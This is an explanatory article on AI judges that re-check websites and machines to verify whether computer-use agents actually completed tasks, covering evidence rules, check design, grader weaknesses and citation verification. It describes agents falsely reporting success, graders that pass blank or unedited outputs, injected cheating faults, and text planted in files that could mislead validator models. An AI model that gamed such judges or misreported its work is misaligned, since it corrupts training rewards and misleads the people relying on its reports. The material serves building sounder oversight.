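# Judges that re-check web and computer state after an agent has acted

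## What a re-checking judge is and why a recording may not be enough

A re-checking judge is an AI model that decides whether another AI model completed a task on a website or computer, and inspects the site or machine itself before deciding. The model that attempts the task is the *actor*. It receives an instruction in ordinary language, reads the screen or the text of the page, and clicks and types. After the actor stops, the *judge* returns a verdict of success or failure.

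In a benchmark, the actor's score is the share of its runs that the judge passes. In reinforcement learning, which runs the actor many times and strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward, the judge's verdict is the reward. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns a verdict of success into a 1 and anything else into a 0, and trains the actor on those numbers. A wrong verdict can therefore do more damage in training than in a benchmark, where it makes the score misleading. If the judge passes failed runs, training strengthens whatever the actor did in them.

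*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example instruction "buy this book". The actor opens a shop, searches for the title, fills in the payment page and clicks the order button. The record of this run is the *trajectory*: screenshots or page text, the actions, and the actor's stated reasoning. It shows that the actor clicked the order button, but confirming that an order exists requires checking the account's order page. That page is part of the *terminal state*, the condition in which the actor leaves the site, account or machine. Facts in the terminal state that determine success but do not appear in the trajectory are called *hidden state*.

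### Scripts, trajectory judges and re-checking judges

Most benchmarks judge each task with a script, a program written for that task to inspect the result. *LoWAgent* (2026), a benchmark of web tasks in low-resource languages, uses scripts that check the final page and the presence, absence or value of database records. For some tasks, the scripts also check that nothing else changed. A script for the book would query the shop's order table for one row with the right title. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests how actors handle single interface components, counts only the committed end state, so if a task requires a click on Apply or Save, the right selection without that click is a failure.

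Scripts are exact and repeatable, but each new task needs its own, and whoever writes it needs access to data that the operator of a real shop would be unlikely to share. *OpenComputer* (2026) reduces the labour by pairing each application with a reusable module of inspection code. Scripts can also be too narrow. In one task that Cui and colleagues examined, the actor had to identify a mountain in a photo and rename the file after it. It saved the file as "Mount Huashan.jpg". The script failed this correct run because it accepted only "Huashan Mountain.jpg", "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Hua.jpg".

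A trajectory judge is a model that reads the instruction and the recording and gives its opinion. It needs no code for each task, so it is easy to apply to any instruction. Judges differ widely in how much of the recording they receive. According to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), the judge in the WebVoyager benchmark receives every screenshot, WebJudge keeps the 30 to 50 that it ranks highest, and others receive only the last few. In a long recording, the deciding screenshot is hard to find among dozens of irrelevant ones, while a short selection may omit it.

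After the actor stops, a re-checking judge can take actions of its own, called *probes*, such as opening the order page, reading the saved file or querying the database. It usually has the trajectory as well, although some designs deliberately withhold part of it. The checker in *StateAct* (2026) gets only the instruction and access to the machine, so the actor's account of what it did cannot influence the verdict. But without the trajectory, a judge may mistake last month's purchase of the book for a new one. To tell them apart, it needs either the recording or a copy of the earlier state. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' system of the same name, stores the state of the applications on its Android test device before each run for this kind of comparison.

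Researchers evaluate a judge by comparing its verdicts with *reference labels*, which come from scripts or from people. Suppose an actor tries to buy books in 100 runs, and 40 of them end in a correct order. The judge passes 45 runs, of which 36 succeeded and nine are *false positives*, failed runs that the judge calls successes. *Precision* is the share of passed runs that succeeded, here 36 out of 45, or 80%. *Recall* is the share of successful runs that the judge passes, here 36 out of 40, or 90%. The judge also correctly fails 51 runs, so 87 of its 100 verdicts match the labels. Its *agreement*, which many papers call accuracy, is therefore 87%.

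### What a recording leaves out

Some facts never appear on screen. Sun and colleagues point to unsaved edits and to operations that fail without a visible warning. In a word processor, the new paragraph may be on the screen while the file on disk still holds the old text, and a run in which the actor saved the file can end on the same image. In the shop, the page may accept the click and the server reject the payment, with no message appearing before the recording stops.

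*LiveUIBench* (2026) describes a case in which the interface was misleading. A user of a wetland sensor application asked for medium priority. The interface acknowledged an update and displayed "Normal" as the selected label, but independent reads of the saved record showed low priority immediately after the change, after a refresh and after reopening. A judge that only reopened the page might have seen the same label, which is a reason to read the stored record as well. This single case doesn't show how often interfaces behave this way.

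Other facts were available during the run but did not reach the judge. For example, if the actor never scrolled down to the quantity field, no screenshot shows whether the order is for one copy or two. *RMSWeb* (2026) reviewed every run on WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, that a judge working mainly from screenshots had marked as failed, and identified those that had actually succeeded. In about 42% of these wrongly failed runs, the screenshots alone were not enough to decide the result, and the deciding evidence was in the page text that the actor had read. About 21% were caused by the judge's faulty reasoning. In the rest, the full set of screenshots was sufficient, but the judge had overlooked some of them or had never received them.

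None of those errors strictly required a second visit to the site. Passing the page text to the judge would have supplied the missing evidence in the 42%. A fuller log can also catch some failures that happen on the server. *Back to Basics* (2026) gives its judge the requests that the site received, but counts only those the site accepted. An accepted request outranks a screenshot, because a screenshot can lag behind the page. A claimed success with no matching request or page state counts as a failure. With this log, the judge of the book purchase could confirm, without opening the account, that the shop had accepted an order. The log would still not show whether the shop cancelled the order a moment later.

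The case for live inspection is therefore strongest when the deciding fact is in stored state and the recording did not capture it. *StructAgent* (2026) shows four manually reviewed disagreements between visual checks and probes of files or application state. The probes corrected both false passes and false failures from the visual checks. But a probe can also match a proxy for the fact it was meant to test, or miss a confirmation that has only just appeared on the screen. In those cases, the visual evidence is more reliable.

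### Agent-as-a-Judge

These judges belong to a wider family called Agent-as-a-Judge, which Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Agent-as-a-Judge* to evaluate code-writing agents. *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-Driven Annotation and Evaluation* (2025) credits their work as the first to apply the idea to such agents. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also trace the concept to them in *AJ-Bench*, a benchmark for judges that can act.

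Zhuge and colleagues gave three coding systems 55 software tasks with 365 requirements. Their judge mapped the project each system produced, located the file relevant to a requirement, read it, and decided whether the requirement was met. Across the three systems, it agreed with the consensus of three human experts about 90% of the time, against about 70% for a model that judged without these tools. They also tested the effect of adding the judge's parts one at a time, using the output of one system, OpenHands. A model that was only asked the question agreed with the experts on 65% of requirements. Adding a map of the project raised this to 76%, reading the files raised it to 82%, and locating the right file first raised it to 90%. Much of the improvement came from access to the evidence and from knowing where to look. However, this judge inspected a folder of code, which stays the same after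 the system finishes, while a shop account can keep changing.

The same experiment also shows that high agreement doesn't always mean a judge is good. One of the coding systems, MetaGPT, rarely met a requirement, so a judge could do well by answering "not met" nearly every time. The plain model judge reached 84.15% agreement on MetaGPT in this way, but only 60% to 65% on the two stronger systems.

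By 2026 the term had spread to fact-checking, mathematics and law. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, define it by contrast with a judge whose evidence is fixed in advance. They write the fixed judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), in which the verdict ŷ depends only on x, the thing under evaluation, and C, the context supplied with it. An Agent-as-a-Judge reaches its verdict through a loop. With n for the final step, the loop is:

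aₜ ∼ π(· | sₜ),  oₜ = Ω(aₜ),  sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ),  ŷ = g(sₙ)

The state sₜ is the information the judge has at step t, and it starts as x plus any initial context. The policy π picks an action aₜ, the action returns an observation oₜ, and the update u adds that observation to the state. When the judge stops, g turns the final state into a verdict. In the book example, s₀ holds the instruction and the recording, a₀ might be "open the order page", and o₀ is what that page lists.

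The definition requires at least one action to obtain evidence, verify something specific, or reassess a judgment in light of another check's findings. Two judges who read the same recording, exchange reasons and revise their opinions meet this requirement even if neither has accessed the website, but repeating the overall score and taking a vote does not. A re-checking judge is a narrower case in which some of the actions access the site or machine after the actor has stopped.

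### Is checking easier than doing?

The usual reason given for trusting a judge built on the same model as the actor is that many tasks are hard to do but easy to check. To buy a book, for example, the actor must find the right edition and complete several pages of forms, while the judge only has to look at the order page.

Cui and colleagues support this answer by testing one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as both actor and judge on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks that run in a test environment. The model succeeded on 55.9% of tasks as actor and gave the right verdict on 83.1% of the runs as judge. On AndroidWorld, a comparable set of phone tasks, the figures were 62.1% and 93.1%.

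The two numbers in each pair measure different kinds of difficulty. An actor that clicks at random completes almost no tasks, but a judge that always answers "success" is right on 55.9% of the desktop runs, because that is how many succeeded. The fair baseline for a judge is the accuracy of always answering "success" or always answering "failure", whichever is higher, and it can be calculated from the actor's success rate.

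| Environment | Actor | Reference label | Actor succeeds | Best constant verdict | Judge's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Test scripts | 55.9% | 55.9% (always "success") | 83.1% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Human annotators | about 65% | about 65% (always "success") | 92.9% |
| OSWorld-Verified | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Test scripts | 22.4% | 77.6% (always "failure") | 85.0% |
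| AndroidWorld | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Test scripts | 62.1% | 62.1% (always "success") | 93.1% |

Comparing a judge's accuracy with an actor's success rate can exaggerate how much easier checking is than doing, as the row for UI-TARS-1.5-7B shows. This much weaker actor, judged by the same Claude model, succeeded on 22.4% of tasks, while the judge was 85.0% accurate. But a constant judge that marks every attempt as a failure would be 77.6% accurate, little more than seven points lower. The Claude judge removes a third of the constant judge's errors. With Claude as the actor, it removes about three fifths of them on the desktop tasks and about four fifths on the phone tasks.

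Some of the remaining errors come from the scripts. Two annotators reviewed the desktop runs by Claude that the scripts had failed, and both passed the same 34, out of 361 runs in total. Counting these as successes raises the actor's success rate, and therefore the score of the always-"success" judge, to about 65%, and raises the real judge's score to 92.9%. On the weaker actor's runs, the judge reaches 93.4% against human labels. The judge therefore has real skill, and more than the script labels suggest, but the gap between 55.9% and 83.1% in the table does not measure how much easier checking is.

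The gap also overstates the value of re-checking. A judge that used the same Claude model but saw only the recording agreed with the scripts on 78.1% of the same desktop runs, so most of the improvement over 55.9% did not require live inspection.

Step counts compare effort more directly. The judge averaged 17.4 steps to the actor's 28.5 on the desktop tasks, and 16.5 to 23.6 on the phone tasks. That is 30% to 40% fewer steps, a smaller reduction than the book example might suggest. Looking up an order is close to the best case, because the judge only has to check one page. Wang and colleagues discuss a task that asks for notes on every slide of a presentation. One slide without notes proves failure, so the judge can stop when it finds one, but it has to check every slide to confirm success. If the instruction had been to buy the cheapest copy of the book on the market, the order page would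 show what the actor paid, but the judge would have to repeat much of the search to learn whether a cheaper copy was available.

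## Writing the checks and ruling on the evidence

Before a judge opens a page to verify an agent's work, it has to decide what the page should show. The task "Buy this book" implies several *checks*, conditions that a judge can test one at a time: an order exists, it is for the right title, and it is for one copy. If the judge leaves out the number of copies, it will pass a run that ordered five. If it adds express delivery, which nobody asked for, it will fail a correct run. Even with the right checks, the judge can rule incorrectly if it accepts the actor's claims without verifying them or treats a failed search as proof that nothing is there.

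Sun and colleagues use a model to write the checks and choose the probes, and then a fixed set of rules to turn the findings into a verdict. They tested this judge on an Android emulator and on desktop machines, where it could read files and databases as well as the screen.

### From an instruction to a list of checks

The judge inspects the applications before it writes its checks. On the Android device, it inspects up to three applications and six databases to find which folders they use and how they organise their records. An instruction such as "save a note" doesn't include the location where the application keeps its notes. A judge that guesses the location may search a folder the application never uses and conclude that the note is missing.

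With that information, the model drafts two lists of checks and merges them into one. Each check covers a single fact about the final state, regardless of how the actor reached it. If the instruction gives a name or a value, the check requires an exact match, but the model may not add conditions that the instruction doesn't imply. It marks a check as *soft* if it concerns something minor or cosmetic, and as *hard* if the run must pass it to succeed, regardless of how the run does on the soft checks.

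The judge uses what it learned during the inspection to decide where to look, but it requires a particular location for success only if the instruction specifies one. If a task asks for a photo, a new image in any standard media folder is enough, even if the camera normally saves to a specific one.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) follow the same order for software in *Agentic Rubrics*. Their agent explores a code repository, then writes a checklist for scoring proposed changes, without running any tests. They used these checklists to score 16 attempts per problem on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. With one coding model they reached 54.2%, at least 3.5 points above the other methods they tried, and they credit the exploration for this result.

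A check is also easier to carry out if it includes where the evidence should be. Wang and colleagues split their judge into a model that writes the checks and rules on them and a model that operates the interface to find the evidence. In one desktop case, the judge had to confirm that Presenter Console, a speaker's view in presentation software, was off, but the recording didn't show the setting. The operating model took nine steps and never found the setting when the check stated only the condition. It confirmed the setting in two steps when the check also gave the menu path, Tools → Options.

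That is a single case, but Wang and colleagues found the same tendency in 33 desktop runs whose recordings lacked the deciding evidence. They compared checks written by a small model they had trained for the job with checks written by GPT-5.4, a general model they had only prompted. The operating model was the same for both. With the trained model's checks, 61.9% of the operating model's actions went towards relevant evidence and 5.5% were aimless scrolling or waiting. With GPT-5.4's checks, the figures were 47.6% and 16.2%. These figures reflect every difference between the two sets of checks, so they don't isolate the effect of including a place.

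A check can name a place and still follow Sun and colleagues' rule, as long as the judge treats the place only as a hint about where to look. For the book purchase, a good check would be "a new order for this title exists; look under Your Orders". If the shop lists the purchase under Pre-orders instead, the run has still succeeded.

### Comparing the account with its earlier state

The word "new" in that check is essential. If the account already held an order for the same book from last month, number 1041, a judge that checks only for an order would pass the run even if the actor did nothing.

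With a copy of the state from before the run, the judge can compare the order numbers for this book before and after. The check "an order exists" passes if there are any order numbers after the run, while "a new order exists since the start" passes only if at least one of them isn't in the earlier copy.

| What the actor did | Orders before | Orders after | "An order exists" | "A new order exists" | "Exactly one new order exists" |
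|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1041 | 1041 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Placed one order | 1041 | 1041, 1107 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Placed the order twice | 1041 | 1041, 1107, 1108 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Only the last check gives the right answer in all three rows. The judge should also compare the order numbers rather than just count the orders. If the page lists only recent purchases, last month's order may drop off as the new one appears, leaving the count at one.

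Sun and colleagues use their stored copy of the earlier state in this way, and they instruct the model to require exact counts of new items, so "take one video" means that exactly one new video must exist. In one case, the actor recorded three clips when asked for one video and reported success. A judge that saw only the final screenshot passed the run, as did an automatically generated script with no record of the earlier state. Sun and colleagues' judge read the phone's media store and rejected the run.

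Doing nothing can also earn a high score on office tasks. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined the graders for 38 tasks at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, along with tasks from the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark. They report that a blank template or the unedited original file can score over 80% when the checks are weak, such as checking whether a file exists.

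Saving the earlier state is routine on a test device, but on a live shop someone has to open and save the order page before the run. If nobody did, the judge can check whether the order was placed after the run began, if the shop displays the order time. With either method, the judge also needs the recording to prove that the actor placed the order, because another person may have used the account in the meantime.

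### Which evidence counts

Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evidence in the recording. *Attested* evidence is an observation of the state itself, such as a file read, a database query or a screenshot taken after an action. *Asserted* evidence records what the actor intended or claimed, including its reasoning and its report that the task is complete. A screenshot taken just before an action is also asserted evidence, because an image of the pointer on the order button shows only an intention to order. The judge can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but can never confirm a check with it alone.

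The software that runs the probes, not the judge model, attaches these labels according to the type of probe. It also rejects any finding that cites a probe the judge never ran, and records whether the evidence is persistent, such as a file or database record, or volatile, such as the current screen, where edits may still be unsaved.

Wang and colleagues put a similar rule in the judge's instructions. The judge must not treat labels in the action history, such as "Done", "saved" or "clicked Submit", as evidence by themselves. A model can fail to follow an instruction, whereas Sun and colleagues' software applies its rule every time.

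Cui and colleagues edit the recording before the judge sees it, to prevent the actor's mistaken ideas about its progress from influencing the judge. They divide the actor's written reasoning at each step into a description of the screen, a plan, and a description of the next action. In a procedure they call memory consolidation, a language model summarises the descriptions and discards the plan. In their example, the actor sees a software update notification, plans to install Spotify through Ubuntu's package system, and opens a terminal. The summary keeps the notification and the terminal but not the plan.

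They measured the effect with F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The runs were attempts at desktop tasks from OSWorld-Verified, and the benchmark's scripts provided the reference labels.

The judge's F1 was 72.2 with consolidation and 69.9 without it for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the weaker actor, and 86.2 and 85.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference in accuracy was about eight of 361 verdicts for the weaker actor and one for the stronger. This fits Cui and colleagues' explanation that a weak actor's reasoning contains more errors, though eight verdicts are little evidence for it.

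Even after consolidation, the descriptions of the screen are still the actor's claims. If the actor writes "the order confirmation is now displayed" while the page shows a payment error, the summary may present this false statement as an observation, and without the surrounding reasoning it may look more reliable than before. Sun and colleagues' rule would still class the statement as asserted evidence. Cui and colleagues' judge can open the screenshot from that step and see the error, but it first has to identify the step as suspect.

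### From findings to a verdict

Once the probes are finished, Sun and colleagues' rules label each check MET if one persistent, attested observation confirms it, UNMET if two separate probes refute it, and UNKNOWN otherwise. The run succeeds if every hard check is MET and fails if any hard check is UNMET. Otherwise, the judge abstains from giving a verdict.

Suppose the judge of the book purchase can read the shop's records. It finds a new order for the right title, but the record it opened doesn't include the quantity. Two checks are MET and the quantity check is UNKNOWN, so the judge would abstain if it stopped here. It then reads the order's line items, which list two copies. One piece of contrary evidence is not enough to mark a check UNMET, so the judge also reads the invoice, which also shows two. The quantity check is now UNMET and the run fails.

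The rule requires more for a refutation because failing to find something is weaker evidence than finding it. If the judge can't find a file, the actor may never have saved it, or the judge may have looked in the wrong folder. Finding the right file with the right contents leaves less doubt, provided the file wasn't there before the run.

These rules suit machines whose files and databases the judge can read. On a live shopping site, the judge can usually read only the web page, and Sun and colleagues classify a view of the current screen as volatile evidence, which can only support other evidence. Applied literally, this rule would leave the judge unable to rule on most purchases. Anyone who adapts it to live websites has to decide whether a freshly loaded order page counts as persistent evidence. The wetland sensor application in *LiveUIBench*, where the page displayed a different value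 from the saved record, shows the risk of counting it.

Even with access to the machine, the judge often abstained. It reached a verdict on 82% of runs on AndroidWorld, 78% on OSWorld and 70% on ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific desktop software. It was more accurate on those runs than on the full set, where Sun and colleagues count an abstention as a failure.

This way of counting protects against false positives, but it also misses successful runs. On OSWorld, the published rates imply that the judge abstained on about 80 of 361 runs, and that slightly more than half of those had succeeded according to the scripts. It wrongly failed only about four successful runs, so nearly all the successes it missed were abstentions. If a training system gives each abstention a reward of zero, it treats those runs as failures. Leaving them out of training avoids this, but the remaining runs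 then come disproportionately from tasks that are easy to check.

Sun and colleagues use different rules when their judge has only a recording and can't gather new evidence. The judge goes through the recording up to three times and marks a check MET only if every completed pass supports it. If the result is still open, the system uses the verdict a model gave after a single quick reading, before the detailed examination began. This happened on 23% of recorded runs from WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites. Every run therefore gets a verdict, but for those runs it comes from the quick reading that the procedure was designed to improve on.

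A judge that can't answer "unknown" may guess in the actor's favour. In one of Shi, Sharma and colleagues' tests, the judge of a financial memo received its text and tables but not its chart images. It marked the chart items correct, although it also wrote that it could not verify the data. After the researchers added a vision model to process the charts, the judge caught a memo in which one bar showed a loss as a gain.

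They also gave their production judge three identical copies of the same work and got scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175, while a program scored all three the same. Sun and colleagues' fixed rules remove this variation from the last step, since the same findings always produce the same verdict. The findings can still vary, because a model chooses the probes and interprets some of the results. When Sun and colleagues run the judge several times on the same final state, a definite verdict outweighs an abstention, and two conflicting verdicts produce an abstention.

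The distinction between hard and soft checks matters equally for programs that award points. Shi, Sharma and colleagues had coding models write 603 grading programs, all of which gave the reference answers full marks. For 38 tasks, they then corrupted the most important number in the document, an error that would make it useless to a professional. None of the 38 programs failed the corrupted version. Twenty-five still gave it a score of 1.0, so they had no effective check on that number. The other 13 detected the error but averaged it with many other items, so the total fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

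For the 13, the central fact should be a hard check, so that a wrong headline number fails the whole document whatever the other items score. Shi, Sharma and colleagues recommend also keeping the partial scores, because an actor in training can learn more from them than from a single pass or fail. For the other 25, somebody must first write the check. To find such gaps, the researchers advise deliberately corrupting a correct answer and confirming that the score drops before anyone uses the grader. A judge's checks for the book could be tested the same way, by changing the title or the quantity in a copy of the order record and seeing whether the verdict changes.

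### Separating investigation from validation

A judge can follow good rules and still misreport what a probe found. In Wang and colleagues' system, the operating model updates the status of each check, and the ruling model accepts that status unless a screenshot clearly contradicts it. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) add a validation step at this point. Most of them work at Scale AI, so their results and the Scale post are not fully independent.

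Their judge, Sauron, receives its checks from the benchmark and concentrates on the evidence. It works with the actor's recording and the saved final state of the environment. In their running example, a user asks an assistant to track February spending and update a report on a house fund. The actor replies that the report is done. Three of the 30 checks show the kinds of evidence involved:

- The stored savings goal should be $20,000, which the judge can read in the final state.
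- The Amazon total in the report should match the account data. The report has $1,147, but the recording shows that the actor had retrieved $1,832.48, so this check fails.
- The actor should have consulted the Chase bank account before reporting the total. Only the order of events in the recording can settle this.

An investigator, which is a language model with search tools, submits each finding as a claim, its type, and the location of its source. A separate component fetches the material at that location. If the claim is exact, such as the $20,000 goal, ordinary code compares it with the stored value. If it needs interpretation, another model call receives only the claim and the cited passage, which keeps the investigator's earlier reasoning from influencing the answer. When the source doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim, the investigator gets the claim back with a reason and can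 revise it.

The investigator then proposes a verdict on each check. A final component accepts the verdict only if the validated claims support it, and stores those claims as a receipt that a person can inspect later. A search without results doesn't prove that something is absent, because the search may have covered only part of the material. The system therefore goes through every recorded tool call to establish that the actor never used a certain tool. Sun and colleagues address the same weakness by requiring a second refutation.

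The two systems also treat unsettled checks differently. Sauron has no option to abstain, so a check counts as not met if the evidence doesn't settle it or the investigator runs out of budget. The system marks the missing evidence, and when the investigator finds that a check can't be settled as written, it adds a note for human reviewers. Counting unsettled checks as not met suits a benchmark that needs a score for every item, but anyone who uses only the scores can't tell a proven failure from an unsettled check.

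Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs by a single agent, Claude Opus 4.8, in a simulated environment of personal data. People had labelled 2,586 checks, about 30% of them as not met. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model, Sauron identified the unmet checks with an F1 of 0.96, against 0.92 for Gandalf, the strongest competing judge, and cost 23% less.

Gandalf could inspect the final state but not the recording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of validation. Their experiments with parts of Sauron removed, run on 860 checks, come closer to doing so. Removing the recording lowered F1 by 0.15, while removing the validation of claims lowered it by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40%. That 0.03 came entirely from claims that need interpretation, since removing only the model call that reviews them had the same effect. Most of Sauron's accuracy on these tasks therefore depends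 on having both the state and the recording. Validation adds less and is fairly expensive.

In a second test, Sanayei and colleagues inserted faults into runs and paired each faulty run with a clean one. Some faults imitated an actor that cheats or makes false claims. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean runs. Gandalf, this time with the full recording, detected 74% and raised a false alarm on 7%. The difference was largest where the recording and the state conflicted. In one group of faults, where an action that should have changed the stored data had no effect, Sauron separated the faulty runs perfectly from the clean ones, while Gandalf flagged the clean runs slightly more often than the faulty ones.

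However, the faults came from templates, not from an actor that had learned to deceive this judge. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that text an actor writes into a file could still mislead the model calls that validate claims.

Sauron's verdicts differed from the human labels on 65 of the 2,586 checks, and Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65. In 48, Sauron had applied the check more strictly than the annotators. In 34 of those, it failed the check over its literal wording or a single clause, while the annotators considered the check satisfied overall. In the other 14, the check described unwanted behaviour, and Sauron counted an action as a violation when the annotators did not. All but three of the 65 disagreements were about how to read the check, not what the evidence showed. More probes would not have settled those disagreements about reading, but stating in each check how strictly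 to apply it might have.

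## Reopening the pages behind an answer

Some tasks change nothing on a website. If a user asks an actor to find a product, compare prices or compile a list with links, the result is a written answer, so the judge has no order or saved file to look up. It can instead open the pages the answer cites and check whether they support what the actor wrote.

Suppose the task is "Find new hardback copies of these three novels, all in stock, for no more than $60 in total, and give a price and a link for each". One line of the answer lists *Middlemarch* at $18.50 and links to a bookshop. The judge has to check whether the page exists, whether it states that price, and whether the copy meets every condition of the task.

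| Question | What a visit to the page can settle | What may stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the page exist? | It does, if it loads and shows the book | If it doesn't load, whether the actor invented the link, the shop removed the page, or the shop blocks automated visitors |
| Does it state $18.50? | Whether it states that price now, to this visitor | Whether it stated that price when the actor looked |
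| Does it satisfy every condition? | Whether this copy is a new hardback and in stock now | Whether all three books cost no more than $60, which depends on the other two pages |

An answer can pass one of these tests and fail another. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written investment research, describes a report that claimed the UK competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. The cited government page existed but gave the closing date as 3 November. Another report correctly put Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion, but its link did not work. A judge that only opens cited pages would reject both claims, even though the one about Synopsys was true. Rejecting the Synopsys claim is right if the task requires a working source.

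Unsupported claims are common. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation, DeepTRACE, in which the citation accuracy of research agents ranged from 40% to 80%.

### How Mind2Web 2 scores an answer

*Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 130 search tasks, each with its own judge of this kind. On a sample of 30 tasks, people took an average of 18 minutes and visited about 110 web pages per task. The actor has to cite a source for every claim. The judge receives the answer and its links, but no recording of the search.

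The checks for each task form a tree. Every leaf is a yes-or-no check that scores 1 or 0, and each node above combines the scores of its children. A child is *critical* if its failure makes the parent worthless, and *non-critical* if the parent can earn partial credit without it. The score s(v) of a node v above the leaves is:

- s(v) = 0, if any critical child scores below 1;
- s(v) = the average score of the non-critical children, if there are any and every critical child scores 1;
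- s(v) = 1, if all the children are critical and all score 1.

For the three novels, the top node could have one critical child, the $60 limit, and three non-critical children, one for each book. Each book would have four critical leaves: the right title, a new hardback, in stock, and the stated price. Suppose two books pass everything, the third link leads to a paperback, and the total is within the limit. The third book scores 0, and the answer scores (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67. If the total were $64, the answer would score 0. A critical node therefore works like a hard check in Sun and colleagues' judge, except that failing it may reduce only one branch to 0 instead of the whole answer.

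The benchmark reports the average score across tasks as *partial completion*, and the share of tasks with a perfect score as the *success rate*. Some nodes are sequential. If the task is to find a paper and then its first author's email address, the judge skips the email check when the paper is wrong.

The trees average 50 nodes, 34 of them leaves, and the largest has 603. To avoid writing every tree by hand, Gou et al. had a language model draft each judge as a Python script and correct its own errors. People then revised the scripts in two rounds, the second time against real answers. Because the script sets the checks before the judge sees an answer, the judge has much less freedom than one that chooses its own checks. You et al. still count such fixed procedures as Agent-as-a-Judge if their findings inform the verdict.

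Each script uses two components, both based on OpenAI's o4-mini. The *Extractor* turns the answer into structured data, such as a title, a price and a link. It is told not to infer anything, so the link field stays empty if the actor gave no link. The *Verifier* then checks each claim. It can check the $60 limit from the answer alone. For a claim with a link, it receives the page's text and screenshots and judges whether they fully support the claim. It may overlook a small spelling difference in a name, but it must reject the claim if the page is irrelevant or inaccessible.

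In the example, the Extractor returns the title, $18.50 and the link, and the Verifier looks for that price on the page. If the page lists $21, the price leaf fails because the actor misreported the price, even if the three books would still cost less than $60.

### Agreement with human reviewers

To test the judges, Gou and colleagues sampled 15 tasks and took two answers to each, from different actors. An evaluator who knew the tasks but had not worked on the judges made the leaf decisions by hand and disagreed with the judges on 35 of 720 checks. The evaluator and a developer of the judges then reviewed the disagreements and attributed 27 of them to human error.

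Of the other eight, three were mistakes by the Verifier. In four, the deciding text was in a collapsed section of the page that the automated visit had not opened. In the eighth, the answer cited two pages that gave different years for the same fact. Gou and colleagues exclude that case and report seven errors, for an accuracy of 99.03%.

Agreement before the review was 95.1%. The higher figure depends on the judgment of someone who had built such judges, and the review covered only disagreements, so mistakes that the evaluator and the judge both made are not counted. The figure also applies to single checks, not whole answers. The seven errors could have affected as many as seven of the 30 answers, although an error in a branch that had already failed would not change the result. Letting the judge click on the page would fix the four errors caused by collapsed text.

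Gou and colleagues keep the scripts for 120 of the tasks private, partly to stop developers from using the judges as a reward in training. According to OSU NLP Group's *Mind2Web 2 Overview*, developers send in their actors' answers and the group runs the evaluation. In the original test in spring 2025, OpenAI Deep Research had the highest success rate of the ten systems, at 28%. People reached 54% on the sample of 30 tasks.

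This method is laborious to extend because every script requires human work. *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) avoids that work. It uses 100 tasks, 46 of them from *Mind2Web 2*, and has a model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, write the conditions from the task itself. The model splits the answer into groups, such as one book with its price and link, and for each group opens only the pages that the actor cited for it. A group is correct only if those pages support every condition that applies to it.

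A reviewer who couldn't see the judge's verdicts labelled 946 groups from 200 answers and agreed with the judge on 94.5% of them. On a subset of 172 groups, a second reviewer agreed with the first on 93.0%. The judge therefore agreed with the first reviewer about as often as another person did. Its agreement rate doesn't show that it is less accurate than the judges in *Mind2Web 2*, because a verdict on a group combines several conditions, while a leaf covers only one. The audit also kept the judge's division of the answer into groups, so it provides little evidence about errors in that step.

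Automation makes judging less consistent. The model writes new conditions for every run, so two actors that attempt the same task may be judged by different ones. If a fixed script is based on a misreading of the task, the error at least applies to every actor equally.

### When the page does not load

A dead link can mean that the actor invented it or that a real page has disappeared. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, to tell these apart. They tested the links that ten models and research agents from 2025 gave when answering research questions. They classed a dead link as a real page that had disappeared if the archive held a copy from any date, and as invented if it held none. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of all links were dead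 and 3% to 13% were classed as invented.

The mix of invented and expired links differed greatly between systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in deep-research mode had the highest share of invented links, at 13.3%. OpenAI's research agent also had many dead links (10.1%), but about two thirds of those pages had once existed, which suggests an outdated search index more than invention.

Rao and colleagues call their figures for invented links lower bounds. However, the archive doesn't cover the whole web, so a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it would count as invented. A missing copy is good evidence that a page never existed, but not proof, so *Deep FinResearch Bench* goes too far when it treats a missing copy as confirmation that the Synopsys link never existed.

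Even an invented link doesn't prove that the actor skipped the research. Gou and colleagues describe a task in which OpenAI's Operator, an actor that uses a browser, reached the correct page but then reported an address that was a few words off. A judge that has only the answer sees a dead link and can't tell that Operator reached the page, which a recording would show.

A judge that treats every page that fails to load as a dead link would reject many citations to live pages. In a second set of questions, written by experts, 6.6% to 17.0% of the links returned an error code that sites often use to block automated visitors. Most of these links led to academic publishers. When Rao and colleagues audited such links with a browser, 99.7% of the pages were live.

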